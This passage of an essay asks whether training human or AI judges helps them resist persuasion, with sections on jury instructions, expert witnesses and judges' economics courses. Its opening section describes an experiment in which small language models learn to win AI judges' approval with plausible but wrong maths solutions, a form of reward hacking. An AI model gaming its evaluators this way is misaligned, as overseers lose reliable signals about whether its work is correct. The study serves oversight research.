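*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives another reason to doubt rules drawn from human work. AI agents are likely to make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, and reviewers may struggle to recognise them even when they would be easy to correct. A course on common errors in medical trials, for example, covers errors that people have made. The paper recommends careful selection and training of judges as one way to improve the training signal, but calls such measures "likely to be insufficient" because human judgement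 is fundamentally limited. Its argument is about automated research on AI alignment, which often lacks clear standards for judging the work, so it should apply less strongly to questions whose answers people can check.

### Experiments with AI judges

If only copied cues and hidden mistakes mattered, better judges might gain little once a persuader had adapted to them. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested how much a judge's quality matters by training two small language models to win the approval of eight AI judges on primary-school maths problems. At each training step, a model wrote eight solutions to each of eight problems, and training made it more likely to produce solutions that the judge had scored above the average for that problem. The judge saw the problem and the solution, but not the correct answer.

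Before training, Wang measured each judge's quality by how often it scored a correct solution above a wrong one, which is the same as percent correct in a choice between two arguments. He also set each judge's acceptance threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions at the start. The table shows the results of training the smaller model, with half a billion parameters, against seven of the judges.

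| Judge | Correct solution scored above a wrong one | Wrong solutions accepted at the start | Wrong solutions accepted late in training | Model's accuracy, start to step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.5% | 16% | 47% | 33% to 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.4% | 27% | 86% | 33% to 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.2% | 28% | 76% | 33% to 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 82.9% | 27% | 89% | 33% to 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 76.2% | 45% | 91% | 33% to 11% |
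| OLMo-2-1B | 75.9% | 43% | 99% | 33% to 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.0% | 45% | 99% | 33% to 9% |

The best judge resisted far better than the rest, but it still eventually accepted almost half of the wrong solutions, three times its original rate. Against the larger model, its acceptance rate for wrong solutions rose from 22% to 54%. Across all 12 pairings of model and judge, the rank correlation between a judge's quality and how badly it was eventually fooled was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Wang notes this interval is too narrow because the pairings share judges and models.

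Meanwhile, the models got little or no better at maths. On problems kept out of training, no pairing raised average accuracy by more than four percentage points at any stage. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the larger model improved by about five points, but the smaller one showed no clear gain.

The wrong solutions that judges accepted were mostly fluent and ordinary-looking. In one that the best judge approved, every step was right except the last, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Anyone who redid the sum would have caught it. The judges had to answer yes or no straight away, without working anything out first, so they had to rely mostly on how plausible the solution looked.

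The value of domain training depends partly on whether a judge's resistance to persuasion comes from its own quality or only from its lead over the persuader. If only the lead counts, the benefit of a course shrinks as AI systems improve. In two comparisons that Wang chose in advance, the judge with the larger lead gave way sooner, in one of them 3.5 times sooner, which counts against the idea that resistance depends on the lead. However, twelve pairings were too few to settle the question, and all but one of the judges were at least as large as the model they faced, whereas overseers of advanced AI may well know less than the system does.

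Wang also checked whether solutions that had fooled one judge would fool another. Those that fooled the weakest Qwen judge had little effect on Llama-3.2-3B, while those that fooled the two stronger Qwen judges worked on it to some extent. So at least some of what the models learned was specific to the judge they trained against. If everyone who took the same course shares a blind spot, a model could learn to exploit it in the same way.

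AI judges are only a rough stand-in for people. These judges were frozen, so they responded to the same solution in the same way every time, and a model could try more than 9,000 solutions on them in 150 steps. A person would get tired, but might also become suspicious after seeing the same sort of mistake repeatedly, or use a calculator. Different people also have different weaknesses. The AI judges are more like the reward model in RLHF, which often stays fixed while the language model trains against it.

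The experiment was also narrow. It used a single task and prompt, two to four training runs per pairing, and models far smaller than today's leading systems.

More importantly for domain training, Wang compared judges that already differed in quality and did not train any of them to judge better, so his results have the same weakness as comparisons between experts and novices. The nearest equivalent of a course would be to fine-tune an AI judge, which means training it further on examples of the task. Wang cites a 2026 study by Huang and colleagues, which found that language models could still learn to fool more accurate checkers of mathematical answers, especially after fine-tuning. He therefore limits his finding about quality to judges that have not been fine-tuned.

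## Do jury instructions make jurors more discerning?

Psychologists who study juries have come closer than Wang to the experiment needed to answer the question, because they randomly assign people to receive a short lesson, usually about eyewitness memory, or no lesson. Like the bookkeeper, jurors must decide how far to trust an account they can't check, and the lesson gives them facts and rules of thumb for doing so. Most eyewitnesses are sincere and don't adapt their story to what jurors have learned, so these experiments resemble a test with a fixed persuader.

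### Why courts warn jurors about eyewitnesses

Mistaken identification is a leading cause of wrongful conviction. By May 2025 the US National Registry of Exonerations listed 3,676 cases since 1989, and 995 of them involved a mistaken witness, as Helm and Chen (2025) report in *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context*. According to *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error*, cross-examination can expose such mistakes only if lawyers know which facts matter and jurors can apply them to the case, and both groups have trouble with this.

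Courts have often assumed that jurors can assess other people's memories because they have memories of their own. In England and Wales, this assumption keeps most memory experts from testifying. But in 1976, a committee led by Lord Devlin concluded that identification evidence is especially risky because even an honestly convinced witness may be wrong. Judges there must now stop cases that depend on very weak identifications and warn jurors in other cases that rely mainly on identification evidence. American courts adopted a similar warning, the Telfaire instruction, in the 1970s.

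*Evaluating witness testimony* (Helm, 2021) reports that most people realise poor light, distance, drink and stress make a witness less reliable, but fewer know how a memory can change afterwards. In a 2006 survey, 94% of memory experts and 60% of laypeople agreed that testimony often reflects information the witness picked up after the event, while 81% of experts and 30% of laypeople agreed that witnesses sometimes pick out someone they have seen in another context. A later meta-analysis of 23 surveys, with 4,669 respondents, put lay agreement at 72% on the first statement and 63% on the second, so jurors still have something to learn, but less than the 2006 survey suggested.

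### Sensitivity and scepticism

Penrod and Cutler (1989), in *Eyewitness Expert Testimony and Jury Decisionmaking*, distinguish three possible effects of teaching jurors about eyewitness memory. Jurors could become more sensitive to the quality of the evidence (discernment), more sceptical of every eyewitness (a higher acceptance threshold), or confused.

They divide sensitivity into knowledge, which is awareness of how a factor such as lighting affects memory, and integration, which is reaching verdicts that reflect this knowledge. Their example of failed integration is a pageant judge who means to give equal weight to beauty, personality and talent, but whose scores depend mostly on beauty. Bergold, Jones and Penrod found a similar failure in mock jurors (people who read or watch an invented trial and give a verdict). The jurors recognised the weakness of a showup, in which police show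 the witness only one suspect, but their verdicts did not reflect it.

In most early experiments, researchers varied whether jurors heard an expert on memory but not how good the identification was, so they couldn't tell whether the expert made jurors more sensitive to the quality of the identification or just more sceptical. A better design varies both, so that greater sensitivity shows up as a wider gap in conviction rates between strong and weak cases.

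### Expert testimony on memory

*Eyewitness, The Expert Psychologist, and The Jury* (Cutler, Penrod and Dexter, 1989) used this design with a realistic videotaped trial. Jurors who heard an expert gave more weight to the conditions in which the witness had seen and identified the culprit, and less to the witness's confidence. They were no more sceptical overall than jurors who heard no expert.

The expert's effect on jurors depended on who had hired her. In further experiments that Penrod and Cutler describe, a defence expert made jurors somewhat more sensitive but not more sceptical, while a court-appointed expert made them only more sceptical. Opposing experts had the largest effect on both sensitivity and scepticism. One proposed explanation is that people think harder about claims from a source they don't fully trust. Jurors may take a court-appointed expert at her word and discount the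 witness without working out whether the expert's points apply. If so, a judge in an AI debate might use a heuristic better when an opponent disputes it.

Later results were less favourable. *Comparing the effectiveness of Henderson instructions and expert testimony* (Jones, Bergold and colleagues, 2017) assigned 452 people to 20 versions of a videotaped trial. Expert testimony reduced convictions whether the eyewitness identification was good or poor. Jurors could distinguish good police procedure from bad without help, but they could not tell good viewing conditions from poor ones, even with expert testimony. With about 23 people per version, the experiment could have missed a modest gain in jurors' sensitivity to these differences.

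### New Jersey's instruction

The New Jersey Supreme Court tried to have judges explain the research to jurors. Its ruling in *Henderson* (2011) led to a new jury instruction the following year. The judge tells jurors that memory does not work like a video recording, then goes through factors such as stress, distance, lighting, the presence of a weapon and how police ran the lineup. The court also suggested that such instructions would reduce the need for expert witnesses.

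Results with the older Telfaire instruction were discouraging. In one experiment, it cut convictions on a strong identification from 41% to 7%. Jurors who heard the instruction treated strong and weak identifications almost alike, since 3% of them convicted on the weak one.

In *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015) tested whether the more detailed instruction did better. They showed 335 people a video of a murder trial that depended on one witness, who had picked the defendant from a set of photographs. In the version with a strong identification, the officer showing the photographs did not know which man was the suspect, warned the witness that the culprit might not be there, and used eight photographs. In the version with a weak identification, the officer knew who the suspect was, gave no such warning,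 used five photographs and confirmed the witness's choice afterwards. Participants then heard either New Jersey's instruction or a brief standard one modelled on Florida's.

With the standard instruction, 23% of people convicted on the weak identification and 26% on the strong one. With New Jersey's instruction, 9% and 12% did. New Jersey's instruction therefore lowered convictions by 14 points in both cases and left the three-point gap between them unchanged. With about 84 people per group, the margin of error on the change in that gap is about 16 points either way, which rules out a large gain in sensitivity but not a modest one.

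Jurors didn't notice that they were failing to use the lesson. Both groups rated their understanding of the instructions at about 5.5 out of 6, and they were about equally confident in their verdicts, at 4.6 to 4.8. New Jersey's instruction didn't make jurors overconfident like the bookkeeper after her course, but it didn't make them less confident either.

Other tests have mostly confirmed the lack of sensitivity, but have not always found the scepticism. *Henderson Instructions* (Dillon, Jones and colleagues, 2017) found, in an experiment with 468 adults, that the instructions made jurors more sceptical of the identification but left their verdicts much the same. No version of the instructions that Jones and colleagues tried changed verdicts. In *Eyewitnesses in the courtroom* (Bergold, Jones and colleagues, 2021), 79 juries of five to nine people deliberated on an attempted-rape case,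 and the instructions affected neither the juries' verdicts nor those of individual jurors.

Jones, Bergold and Penrod got slightly better results. In two experiments, they varied eight factors one at a time, and neither the factors nor the instructions made a difference. The instructions helped only when the researchers combined several factors to make the identification extremely good or poor.

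Instructions from court judges seem to have little influence in general. Papailiou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 150 effects in which the average correlation between receiving an instruction and jurors' behaviour was 0.07, which accounts for about half a percent of the variation. Some jurors may hardly take the instructions in. *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory* (2024) describes a test of a different instruction, about false information raised during deliberation. Only 6.5% of participants mentioned this instruction when asked to summarise what the court judge had told them, and a quarter did not remember it even when asked about it directly.

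### Lessons that seem to have worked

The clearest success is the interview-identification-eyewitness aid, or I-I-Eye. *The Interview Identification Eyewitness Factor (I-I-Eye) Method for Analyzing Eyewitness Testimony* (Pawlenko and colleagues, The Jury Expert, 2013) describes an experiment in which 293 psychology students viewed 24 slides and then read a 27-page transcript of a trial for robbery and murder. The slides listed three things for students to examine in order: how police interviewed the witness, how they ran the identification, and the conditions at the crime scene. They also gave examples of good and bad practice. The transcript had a strong and a weak version, which differed on eleven points of police procedure.

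Among students who saw the aid, 55% convicted when the identification was strong and 16% when it was weak. Among those who saw general slides about jury duty, 30% convicted in both cases. A third group read about five factors that the US Supreme Court recommended in 1972, including the witness's view, attention and confidence. They convicted more often on the weak identification (36%) than on the strong one (27%), though the difference could be chance. At least four of the five factors were the same in both transcripts, so the list gave these students little help in telling the strong identification from the weak one.

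*Improving the evaluation of eyewitness evidence in legal decision‐making* (Saraiva, Bertoldo and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments, with 324 and 322 participants, on an aid for judging such evidence. The aid helped people recognise strong cases but did little when the evidence was weak. This is still a gain in discernment, but it wouldn't prevent many wrongful convictions. One of the researchers, Richard Wise, had devised the aid, which makes tests by other people more valuable.

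In *Improving the effectiveness of the Henderson instruction safeguard against unreliable eyewitness identification*, Jones and Penrod (2018) used features of the aid to revise New Jersey's instruction. The revised version made jurors more sensitive to viewing conditions than no instruction did, while the original had no effect. *Sensitizing Jurors to Factors Influencing the Accuracy of Eyewitness Identification* (Jones, 2015) lists the changes: the new text was shorter, prompted jurors to consider how each factor affects accuracy, and used general wording instead of referring to the facts of the case. Because the revision combined these changes, the result doesn't show which of them helped.

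Helm instead explained the research behind the warnings. She gave 411 British adults a short case based on that of Sam Hallam, whose 2005 murder conviction an appeal court quashed in 2012. In the strong version, two witnesses independently linked the defendant to the killing straight away. In the weak version, the first witness named him only after seeing him in the street the next day, and the second only after hearing his name from the first. All eight memory experts who read the weak version said they would acquit.

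Before reading the case, some participants received a "basic direction", a list of warnings such as that a convincing witness may be wrong. Others received a "training direction", which gave examples of false memories from experiments and explained how they arise. The training direction cut guilty verdicts in the weak case from 41% to 24% and left them almost unchanged in the strong case. The basic direction had no detectable effect on verdicts. However, the difference between the training direction's effects in the two cases was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), so it is uncertain whether the training made participants better at telling a weak case from a strong one.

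The table compares the three experiments that report verdicts for both kinds of case. It includes d′, calculated by treating a conviction as acceptance of the identification.

| Experiment | What jurors received | Guilty, strong case | Guilty, weak case | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papailiou and colleagues | Standard instruction | 26% | 23% | 0.10 |
| | New Jersey's instruction | 12% | 9% | 0.17 |
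| Pawlenko and colleagues | Jury-duty slides | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| | Supreme Court's five factors | 27% | 36% | −0.25 |
| | I-I-Eye aid | 55% | 16% | 1.12 |
| Helm | No direction | 72% | 41% | 0.81 |
| | Training direction | 73% | 24% | 1.34 |

### What the successful lessons had in common

Timing may have helped. Helm argues that jurors build a story from the evidence as they hear it, so a lesson at the end comes after they have settled on what happened. Both the I-I-Eye slides and her training direction came before the evidence, while court judges usually give their instructions afterwards. But her basic direction also came before the evidence, and it did not change verdicts.

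The length of the instructions doesn't explain the results well. New Jersey's instruction took about 15 minutes to read, compared with five for the standard one. Papailiou and colleagues suggest that hearing about eyewitnesses' failings for so long could make jurors suspicious of all eyewitnesses. Jones's shorter version did better than the original, which fits this idea. But Helm's training direction was more detailed than the basic one and seemed to work better.

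New Jersey's instruction may also have failed because it is vague in places. Jurors hear that high stress impairs memory but not how much stress counts as high, so a cautious juror might discount any witness who was under some stress. But jurors also failed to apply some guidance that was precise. The instruction called for at least six photographs, and they still did not treat a lineup of eight differently from a lineup of five.

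The lessons that worked did more to show jurors how to use a fact. Pawlenko's students learned an order for examining the evidence, Jones's jurors received prompts about how each factor affects accuracy, and Helm's readers saw examples of how a memory goes wrong. This practical guidance is the most plausible explanation for the lessons' success, though none of these experiments varied it on its own. The explanation also fits the distinction between knowledge and integration, since jurors may know a rule without seeing what it implies for their case.

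Asking jurors to assess the evidence before they choose a verdict might also help them integrate it. Berman (2015), in *Eyewitness Identification Jury Instructions*, found that jurors were most sensitive when they assessed the evidence first and had received instruction on every eyewitness factor. In Jones's experiment, however, assessing the evidence before rather than after the verdict made no difference.

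Who delivers the lesson may matter too. Jurors who hear the court judge dwell on the failings of eyewitnesses may take it as a hint that the eyewitness in this case is unreliable. Pawlenko's students saw the slides outside the trial, so they had less reason to read them that way. But Helm presented her training direction as coming from the court judge, which counts against this explanation. Papailiou and colleagues propose testing it directly by having someone other than the court judge deliver New Jersey's instruction and having the court judge deliver the I-I-Eye aid.

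### Invented cases and genuine witnesses

In an invented trial there is usually no fact about whether the witness was right, so researchers call an identification strong if it meets their criteria. The lesson often teaches the same criteria, so jurors who follow it mechanically will look discerning. Pawlenko and colleagues reduced this problem a little by including factors in the slides that never came up in the transcript. Unlike the infection drug study, theirs did not include cases where the usual rules point to the wrong answer.

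The rules in jury instructions can also be misleading. New Jersey's instruction describes a witness's confidence as a generally unreliable guide to accuracy. But Helm and Chen cite an analysis of 15 studies in which, under fair conditions, witnesses who were at least 90% confident were right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 65% for those who were at most 20% confident. A juror who learns to ignore confidence altogether will therefore sometimes disregard good evidence, although confidence is much less informative by the time of a trial, when feedback from police may have inflated it.

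Experiments with genuine witnesses avoid the first problem because the researchers know which witnesses were right. Helm and Chen used recordings of people who had watched a staged laptop theft and then picked someone from a lineup. They asked 487 American adults to each judge two correct identifications and two false ones. The participants accepted 78% of the correct ones and 37% of the false ones.

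Neither of the two instructions tested made people significantly more accurate. One was a traditional warning that a convincing witness may be wrong. The other gave the accuracy to expect from witnesses with low, moderate and high confidence (about 65%, 75% and 95%). These numbers did not change how people used a witness's confidence, though they could have been useful, since witnesses who were right were on average over 20 points more confident than those who were wrong.

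Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. They were more confident when they accepted a correct identification than when they rejected one, but when the identification was false, their confidence did not predict whether they had spotted the mistake.

Jury instructions can even make people trust the wrong witnesses. In *The effectiveness of judicial instructions on eyewitness evidence*, Skalon and Beaudry (2020) showed each of 232 people the identification and testimony of one of 16 genuine witnesses, some of whom had gone through a suggestive identification procedure. Instructions used in Victoria, Australia, did not help people tell accurate witnesses from inaccurate ones. When the witness had gone through a suggestive procedure, people who had read the instructions were more willing to believe the witness than people who hadn't.

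All the successful lessons were therefore tested on invented cases. The experiments with genuine witnesses are not a fair comparison, because they used standard instructions or brief guidance rather than the I-I-Eye aid or Helm's training direction. Testing those two on genuine witnesses would show whether they make jurors more accurate or only better at applying a checklist.

Mock-jury experiments are also limited because the participants are often students or online volunteers, they see a short version of a trial, and their verdicts have no real consequences. Penrod and Cutler found that people eligible for jury service gave judgements similar to those of students, so the choice of participants is less worrying. The length of the trial could matter more. Papailiou and colleagues calculate that a 15-minute instruction takes up 43% of a 35-minute trial but only 1% of a 25-hour one, so the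 effect of instructions, good or bad, may be much weaker in a real court.

These experiments also don't test how police would adapt to trained jurors. That adaptation might be beneficial, because police who wanted to satisfy such jurors could have lineups run by officers who don't know which person is the suspect, which would make identifications more reliable.

### When extra scepticism is justified

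A lesson that only makes jurors more sceptical may still be an improvement if they start out too trusting. The participants in Helm and Chen's experiment leaned towards belief, since they accepted more than a third of the false identifications and rejected less than a quarter of the correct ones. Papailiou and colleagues also cite the jurist William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

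Taken literally, that principle sets a low bar for New Jersey's instruction. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the instruction does more good than harm as long as more than one in eleven of the defendants it saves from conviction is innocent. An experiment with invented trials can't measure that share. This experiment also doesn't show that its jurors were too trusting, because only about a quarter of them convicted under the standard instruction. A juror can believe a witness is probably right and still acquit, since the law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

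Because the warning makes jurors more sceptical but not more discerning, Papailiou and colleagues suggest that the court judge could read it only when police had used poor procedures. If jurors responded as they did in the experiment, 9% would convict on the weak identification and 26% on the strong one, a gap of 17 points instead of three. The gain would depend on the court judge recognising weak identifications. Developers who attached warnings to only some AI arguments would likewise need a reliable way to choose which ones.

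## Can jurors and judges learn to weigh expert witnesses?

Jurors can at least picture what an eyewitness describes, but an expert witness reports conclusions from a field jurors have probably never studied, and the opposing side's expert may contradict them. Courts admit expert witnesses because jurors lack specialist knowledge, but jurors need some of that knowledge to tell which expert is right. The bookkeeper has the same problem when two AI systems disagree about a drug trial.

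Expert witnesses also resemble AI persuaders more than most eyewitnesses do, because lawyers pick experts who will help their side and can prepare those experts for the jury. Experiments usually leave out this selection and preparation, since the experts in them follow a fixed script.

### Credentials and complex testimony

When jurors can't follow an expert's testimony, they may rely on the expert's qualifications instead. In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed 54 mock jurors a videotaped civil trial. Two scientists testified on whether PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, could have caused the plaintiff's illness. The researchers varied how complex the expert's testimony was and how strong the expert's credentials were.

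Jurors found the better-qualified expert more persuasive when the testimony was highly complex. When it was simpler, they relied mainly on what the expert said, and credentials made little difference. The size of the effect is uncertain because each version had only 13 or 14 people. Still, the pattern fits theories of persuasion in which people who can't assess an argument rely on cues about its source.

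Credentials are a reasonable cue when only one side has a qualified toxicologist, but they don't help when both sides do. The result also suggests that a well-qualified expert with a weak argument would gain by making it hard to follow. An AI persuader has no degree, but it can use jargon and citations instead, so it may also gain from complexity. Domain training could reduce that gain if it let judges follow more of the argument for themselves.

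### Flaws that jurors notice

Even testimony that jurors can follow may rest on bad research. McAuliff and Kovera (2008) tested whether mock jurors notice a missing control group, the flaw that the bookkeeper learned to look for. The jurors considered a hostile-workplace lawsuit in which the plaintiff's expert described a study. The researchers varied whether the study had a control group and whether it had appeared in a journal. Margaret Kovera's *Expert Evidence*, a summary of this research, reports that jurors high in "need for cognition", meaning they enjoy effortful thinking, understood the problem better than other jurors.

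McAuliff and Duckworth (2010), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, tested a wider range of research flaws, using a child-abuse case. The expert's study was either valid or had one of three faults: no control group, a confound (some other difference between the groups that could explain the result), or a risk that the experimenter's expectations had influenced the outcome. Jurors rated the valid study higher than the one without a control group, but not higher than the other two. When the study lacked a control group, publication made jurors rate the defendant as more likely to be guilty, perhaps because it led them to trust research they would otherwise have doubted.

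These results suggest that the bookkeeper's rule covers the flaw people are already most likely to notice. It would be more useful, but harder, to teach her about confounds, as when a study compares patients who took the migraine tablet with patients who declined it.

### Opposing experts

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the ruling that governs scientific evidence in US federal courts, the Supreme Court expected cross-examination and opposing experts to expose weak research that reached a jury. According to Kovera, cross-examination does not seem to make jurors more sensitive to flaws in a study. Opposing experts do identify the flaws when lawyers ask them to testify against bad research. But Levett and Kovera (2008) found that this testimony made jurors more sceptical of expert evidence without helping them tell good research from bad.

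Objections to a study's methods are easy to raise but hard for jurors to check. The second AI system is right when it tells the bookkeeper that the infection study had no control group, but the study is still sound. Jurors who can't tell whether an objection matters may trust the study less each time they hear one.

In the eyewitness experiments that Penrod and Cutler describe, opposing experts increased jurors' sensitivity as well as their scepticism. Those experts disagreed about what can distort a memory, a subject jurors can relate to their own experience. Research methods are less familiar, which may explain why jurors got less from hearing experts argue about them.

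Some apparent successes don't show that jurors learned to tell sound testimony from invalid testimony. In a mock trial for sexual assault, 155 people heard invalid testimony about a hair comparison, followed by either a defence expert or instructions from the court judge. The defence expert explained the limits of the testimony and raised the number of not-guilty verdicts, while the instructions had no effect. None of the jurors heard sound testimony, so the study can't show whether the defence expert would have raised not-guilty verdicts in that case too.

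In court, doubt about both experts favours the side without the burden of proof. The same scepticism would do less damage in an AI debate, where equal doubt about both sides favours neither. It would do more damage if overseers approved or rejected a single AI system's work after reading a critic's objections, since an overseer who gave every objection the same weight would reject good work too.

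### A four-minute lesson in forensic science

Short videos have given better results. Criminal Legal News describes a four-minute video made by a team of psychologists, forensic experts and a lawyer. A narrator explains what a forensic expert does and how examiners compare patterns such as fingerprints, tyre marks and shoe prints. The narrator then goes through what experts may and may not say under US Department of Justice guidelines. For example, they may not claim that their method never makes errors.

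In the first study, *Forensic Science Informational Video Can Help Mock Jurors* (2023), people who had watched the video gave improper testimony lower ratings than people who had not. The lower ratings could have reflected general distrust of forensic evidence, so the researchers included proper testimony in a second study. For *Improving Juror Assessments of Forensic Testimony and Its Effects on Decision-Making* (2023), LaBat and colleagues recruited 641 adults eligible for jury service and showed them a 45-minute mock trial. The expert broke three of the guidelines in one version and followed them in another.

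FIU News' *Juries that don't understand forensic science can send innocent people to prison* reports that people who had not seen the video rated both kinds of testimony highly. Viewers were more likely to rate the improper testimony below the proper testimony, and the video did not make them distrust fingerprint evidence in general. Better discernment would produce this pattern. Like Pawlenko's slides on eyewitnesses, the video came before the evidence and taught people what to look for.

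It also shares a weakness with those slides, because the researchers defined bad testimony by the same guidelines that the video taught. The guidelines govern how experts describe their conclusions. An examiner who compared two fingerprints carelessly could still describe the result in approved language, and a juror who relied on the video would have no reason to object. If experts adapted by using that language, jurors would benefit from hearing fewer exaggerated claims, but they would be no better at spotting a mistaken match.

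### Court judges as gatekeepers

*Daubert* also made trial judges responsible for keeping unreliable science away from juries. The Manhattan Institute lists the criteria that the Supreme Court gave them:

- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and whether a test could prove it wrong (falsifiability);
- whether other scientists have reviewed it before publication (peer review);
- its known or potential error rate, and whether standards control its use;
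- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it.

These are domain heuristics for science as a whole, and court judges received them with little instruction in how to use them. In *Asking the gatekeepers*, Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001) surveyed a representative sample of 400 state court judges, partly through structured telephone interviews. Most could explain peer review and general acceptance, but only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability or of error rates.

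The criteria that most of them understood concern what other scientists think of the work, while the other two require examining the work itself. In published opinions from the years after the ruling, court judges scrutinised expert evidence more actively but still relied most on general acceptance, the main test before *Daubert*. Relying on other scientists is often sensible for someone who can't assess a study directly, but it gives little protection when a whole field has accepted a weak method.

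Kovera and McAuliff (2000), in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, tested whether court judges with scientific training were better at weighing expert evidence. The judges read a description of an expert's research, and the researchers varied whether the study was valid and whether it had been peer reviewed. Judges with scientific training rated the valid study higher than untrained judges did and rated a study with a confound lower, so general suspicion could not explain both differences.

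This evidence has two limits. The court judges were trained before the experiment, so those who chose training may already have been better at scientific reasoning. The judges as a group were also no more likely to let a jury hear valid research than flawed research, with about 17% saying they would admit the evidence in either case. Some of them may have seen a flaw without acting on it, like the jurors who recognised a poor police procedure and convicted anyway.

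### Economics courses and appeals

Two studies of economics courses examined court judges' decisions in real cases. The first concerns antitrust law, which forbids companies to restrict competition unreasonably. A judge may have to predict how a merger will affect prices after hearing economists for each side disagree. When an American Bar Association task force surveyed 42 antitrust economists, only 24% thought judges usually understood the economic issues.

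In *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?*, Baye and Wright (2011) collected 714 antitrust decisions from 1996 to 2006. They recorded whether each court judge had previously attended a basic economics course at the Law and Economics Center of George Mason University, where Wright worked. They counted a case as complex if the decision contained at least one of 14 terms, such as "regression" or "expert report", and found 222 complex cases and 492 simple ones.

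Parties appealed 22.7% of the 97 decisions by trained judges and 35.5% of the 617 by untrained ones. But trained judges heard different cases. They decided very few merger disputes, for example, which parties appealed especially often. Baye and Wright therefore used regression to compare decisions from the same year, region and type of case, with the same type of plaintiff. In simple cases, appeals against trained judges were still about 11 percentage points less likely. In complex cases they were about 9 points more likely, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

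Baye and Wright conclude that basic economics training helps court judges in simple cases but does not prepare them for complex ones. That is plausible, but the data support it only weakly. With all the controls, the result for simple cases is significant only at the 10% level. The estimate for complex cases is so imprecise that it is compatible with anything from a 15-point fall in appeals to a 32-point rise. The 20-point gap between the two estimates is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so training may have had the same effect in both kinds of case.

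The court judges also chose whether to attend. Baye and Wright controlled for the party of the president who appointed each judge, the judge's antitrust experience and any postgraduate degree, and the result hardly changed. They acknowledge that more intellectually curious judges may both seek out courses and write better decisions. Their analysis compares trained judges with untrained ones, rather than the same judges before and after the course.

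### What an appeal rate measures

No one can check antitrust rulings against known correct answers, so Baye and Wright used appeals as a proxy for accuracy. They reasoned that the parties have economists who can tell them whether the judge made a mistake, and that because appeals cost money, a party that appeals probably believes it can show an error.

Parties also appeal for reasons unrelated to the judge's grasp of economics, such as a disputed point of law, large sums at stake or unusually determined lawyers. Some cases look uncontested because the parties settled before an appeal court ruled. Baye and Wright discuss most of these problems, but could control for the stakes only indirectly.

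A harder problem is that appeals can fall even if training does not make court judges right more often. A judge who has learned to write like an economist may persuade the losing side that an appeal is hopeless. The losing side might also expect appeal judges who took the same course to agree with the decision. By 1990 the programme had trained 67 members of the federal appeal courts.

Appeal courts reversed 13.6% of the trained judges' decisions that came before them and 23.7% of the untrained judges'. Reversals might be a better measure because other judges have examined the decision, but only about 22 decisions by trained judges went to appeal, so the 13.6% represents three reversals. Reversal rates also wouldn't reveal a mistake that the appeal judges had learned on the same course. Developers would face a similar problem if they measured a course for AI overseers by how often other graduates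 of the course disputed the overseers' verdicts.

### The Manne programme

The centre's main course was the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, named after its founder, the legal scholar Henry Manne. It ran from 1976 to 1998, in sessions of about two weeks at a beachside hotel, and pro-business foundations and companies provided much of the money. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024) studied how judges' rulings changed after they attended.

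Suppose two judges sit on the same appeal court, and one attends the course in 1980 and the other in 1984. The researchers compare how the first judge's rulings changed after 1980 with how the second judge's changed over the same years. This removes the effects of anything that affected the whole court, such as a new statute, and of lasting differences between the two judges. Courts mostly assign cases at random, so both judges should have seen similar ones. For its first decade the course was oversubscribed and gave places to whoever applied first, so the exact year a judge attended was partly luck.

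The main comparison excludes judges who never attended, because their rulings were already on a different trend. The design can't measure long-term effects well, because the judge used for comparison soon takes the course too.

| Outcome | Estimated change after the course | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeal-court opinions | up 0.3 standard deviations | fades in the long run |
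| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | up 16 to 17 points | some sign that votes were already shifting before the course |
| Conservative votes in economic cases | up 5 to 30 points | based on a hand-coded 5% of cases |
| Conservative votes in other cases | up 2 to 6 points | could be chance |
| Prison sentences after a criminal conviction | up 6 points | data begin only in 1992 |

The researchers used software that places words with similar meanings near each other, and measured economic language by how close an opinion's words were to terms such as "externality" and "transaction costs". They found no increase in statistical language, and possibly a decrease. The court judges seem to have adopted the concepts of economics more than its methods for weighing evidence.

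The result for regulatory agencies matters most here, but it is open to some doubt. In the main analysis, judges had begun to vote against agencies more often in the three years before they attended the course. Ash and colleagues found that several small changes to the analysis removed this earlier trend but not the effect of the course. They still can't rule out that judges signed up because their views were already changing.

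Cao also found contrary evidence on language. In federal district courts, a judge's law school predicted the use of economic language, but training after appointment did not. The choice of comparison group may explain part of the disagreement with Ash and colleagues. In their data, the effect on language is no longer significant when they add judges who never attended the training, many of whom were learning about economics elsewhere.

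Even the lowest estimate for conservative votes in economic cases, a rise of five percentage points, implies a sizeable influence. Before the course, attendees voted conservatively in 46% of these cases, so the course could change only the other 54%. A five-point rise means it changed about 9% of those votes. The researchers compare this with an estimate that Fox News persuaded 11.6% of viewers who would not otherwise have voted Republican to do so.

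### How a rigorous course can persuade

The instructors could persuade court judges without saying anything false. Ash and colleagues stress that the programme taught only mainstream economics, and they argue that its rigour made it more persuasive, because judges are sceptical professionals who would have seen through propaganda. An economist with a reputation to protect has to report what the analysis shows, so a judge has good reason to listen even if the sponsors hope for a particular result. They draw on Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, in which a prosecutor gains by choosing the investigation and then reporting the result honestly.

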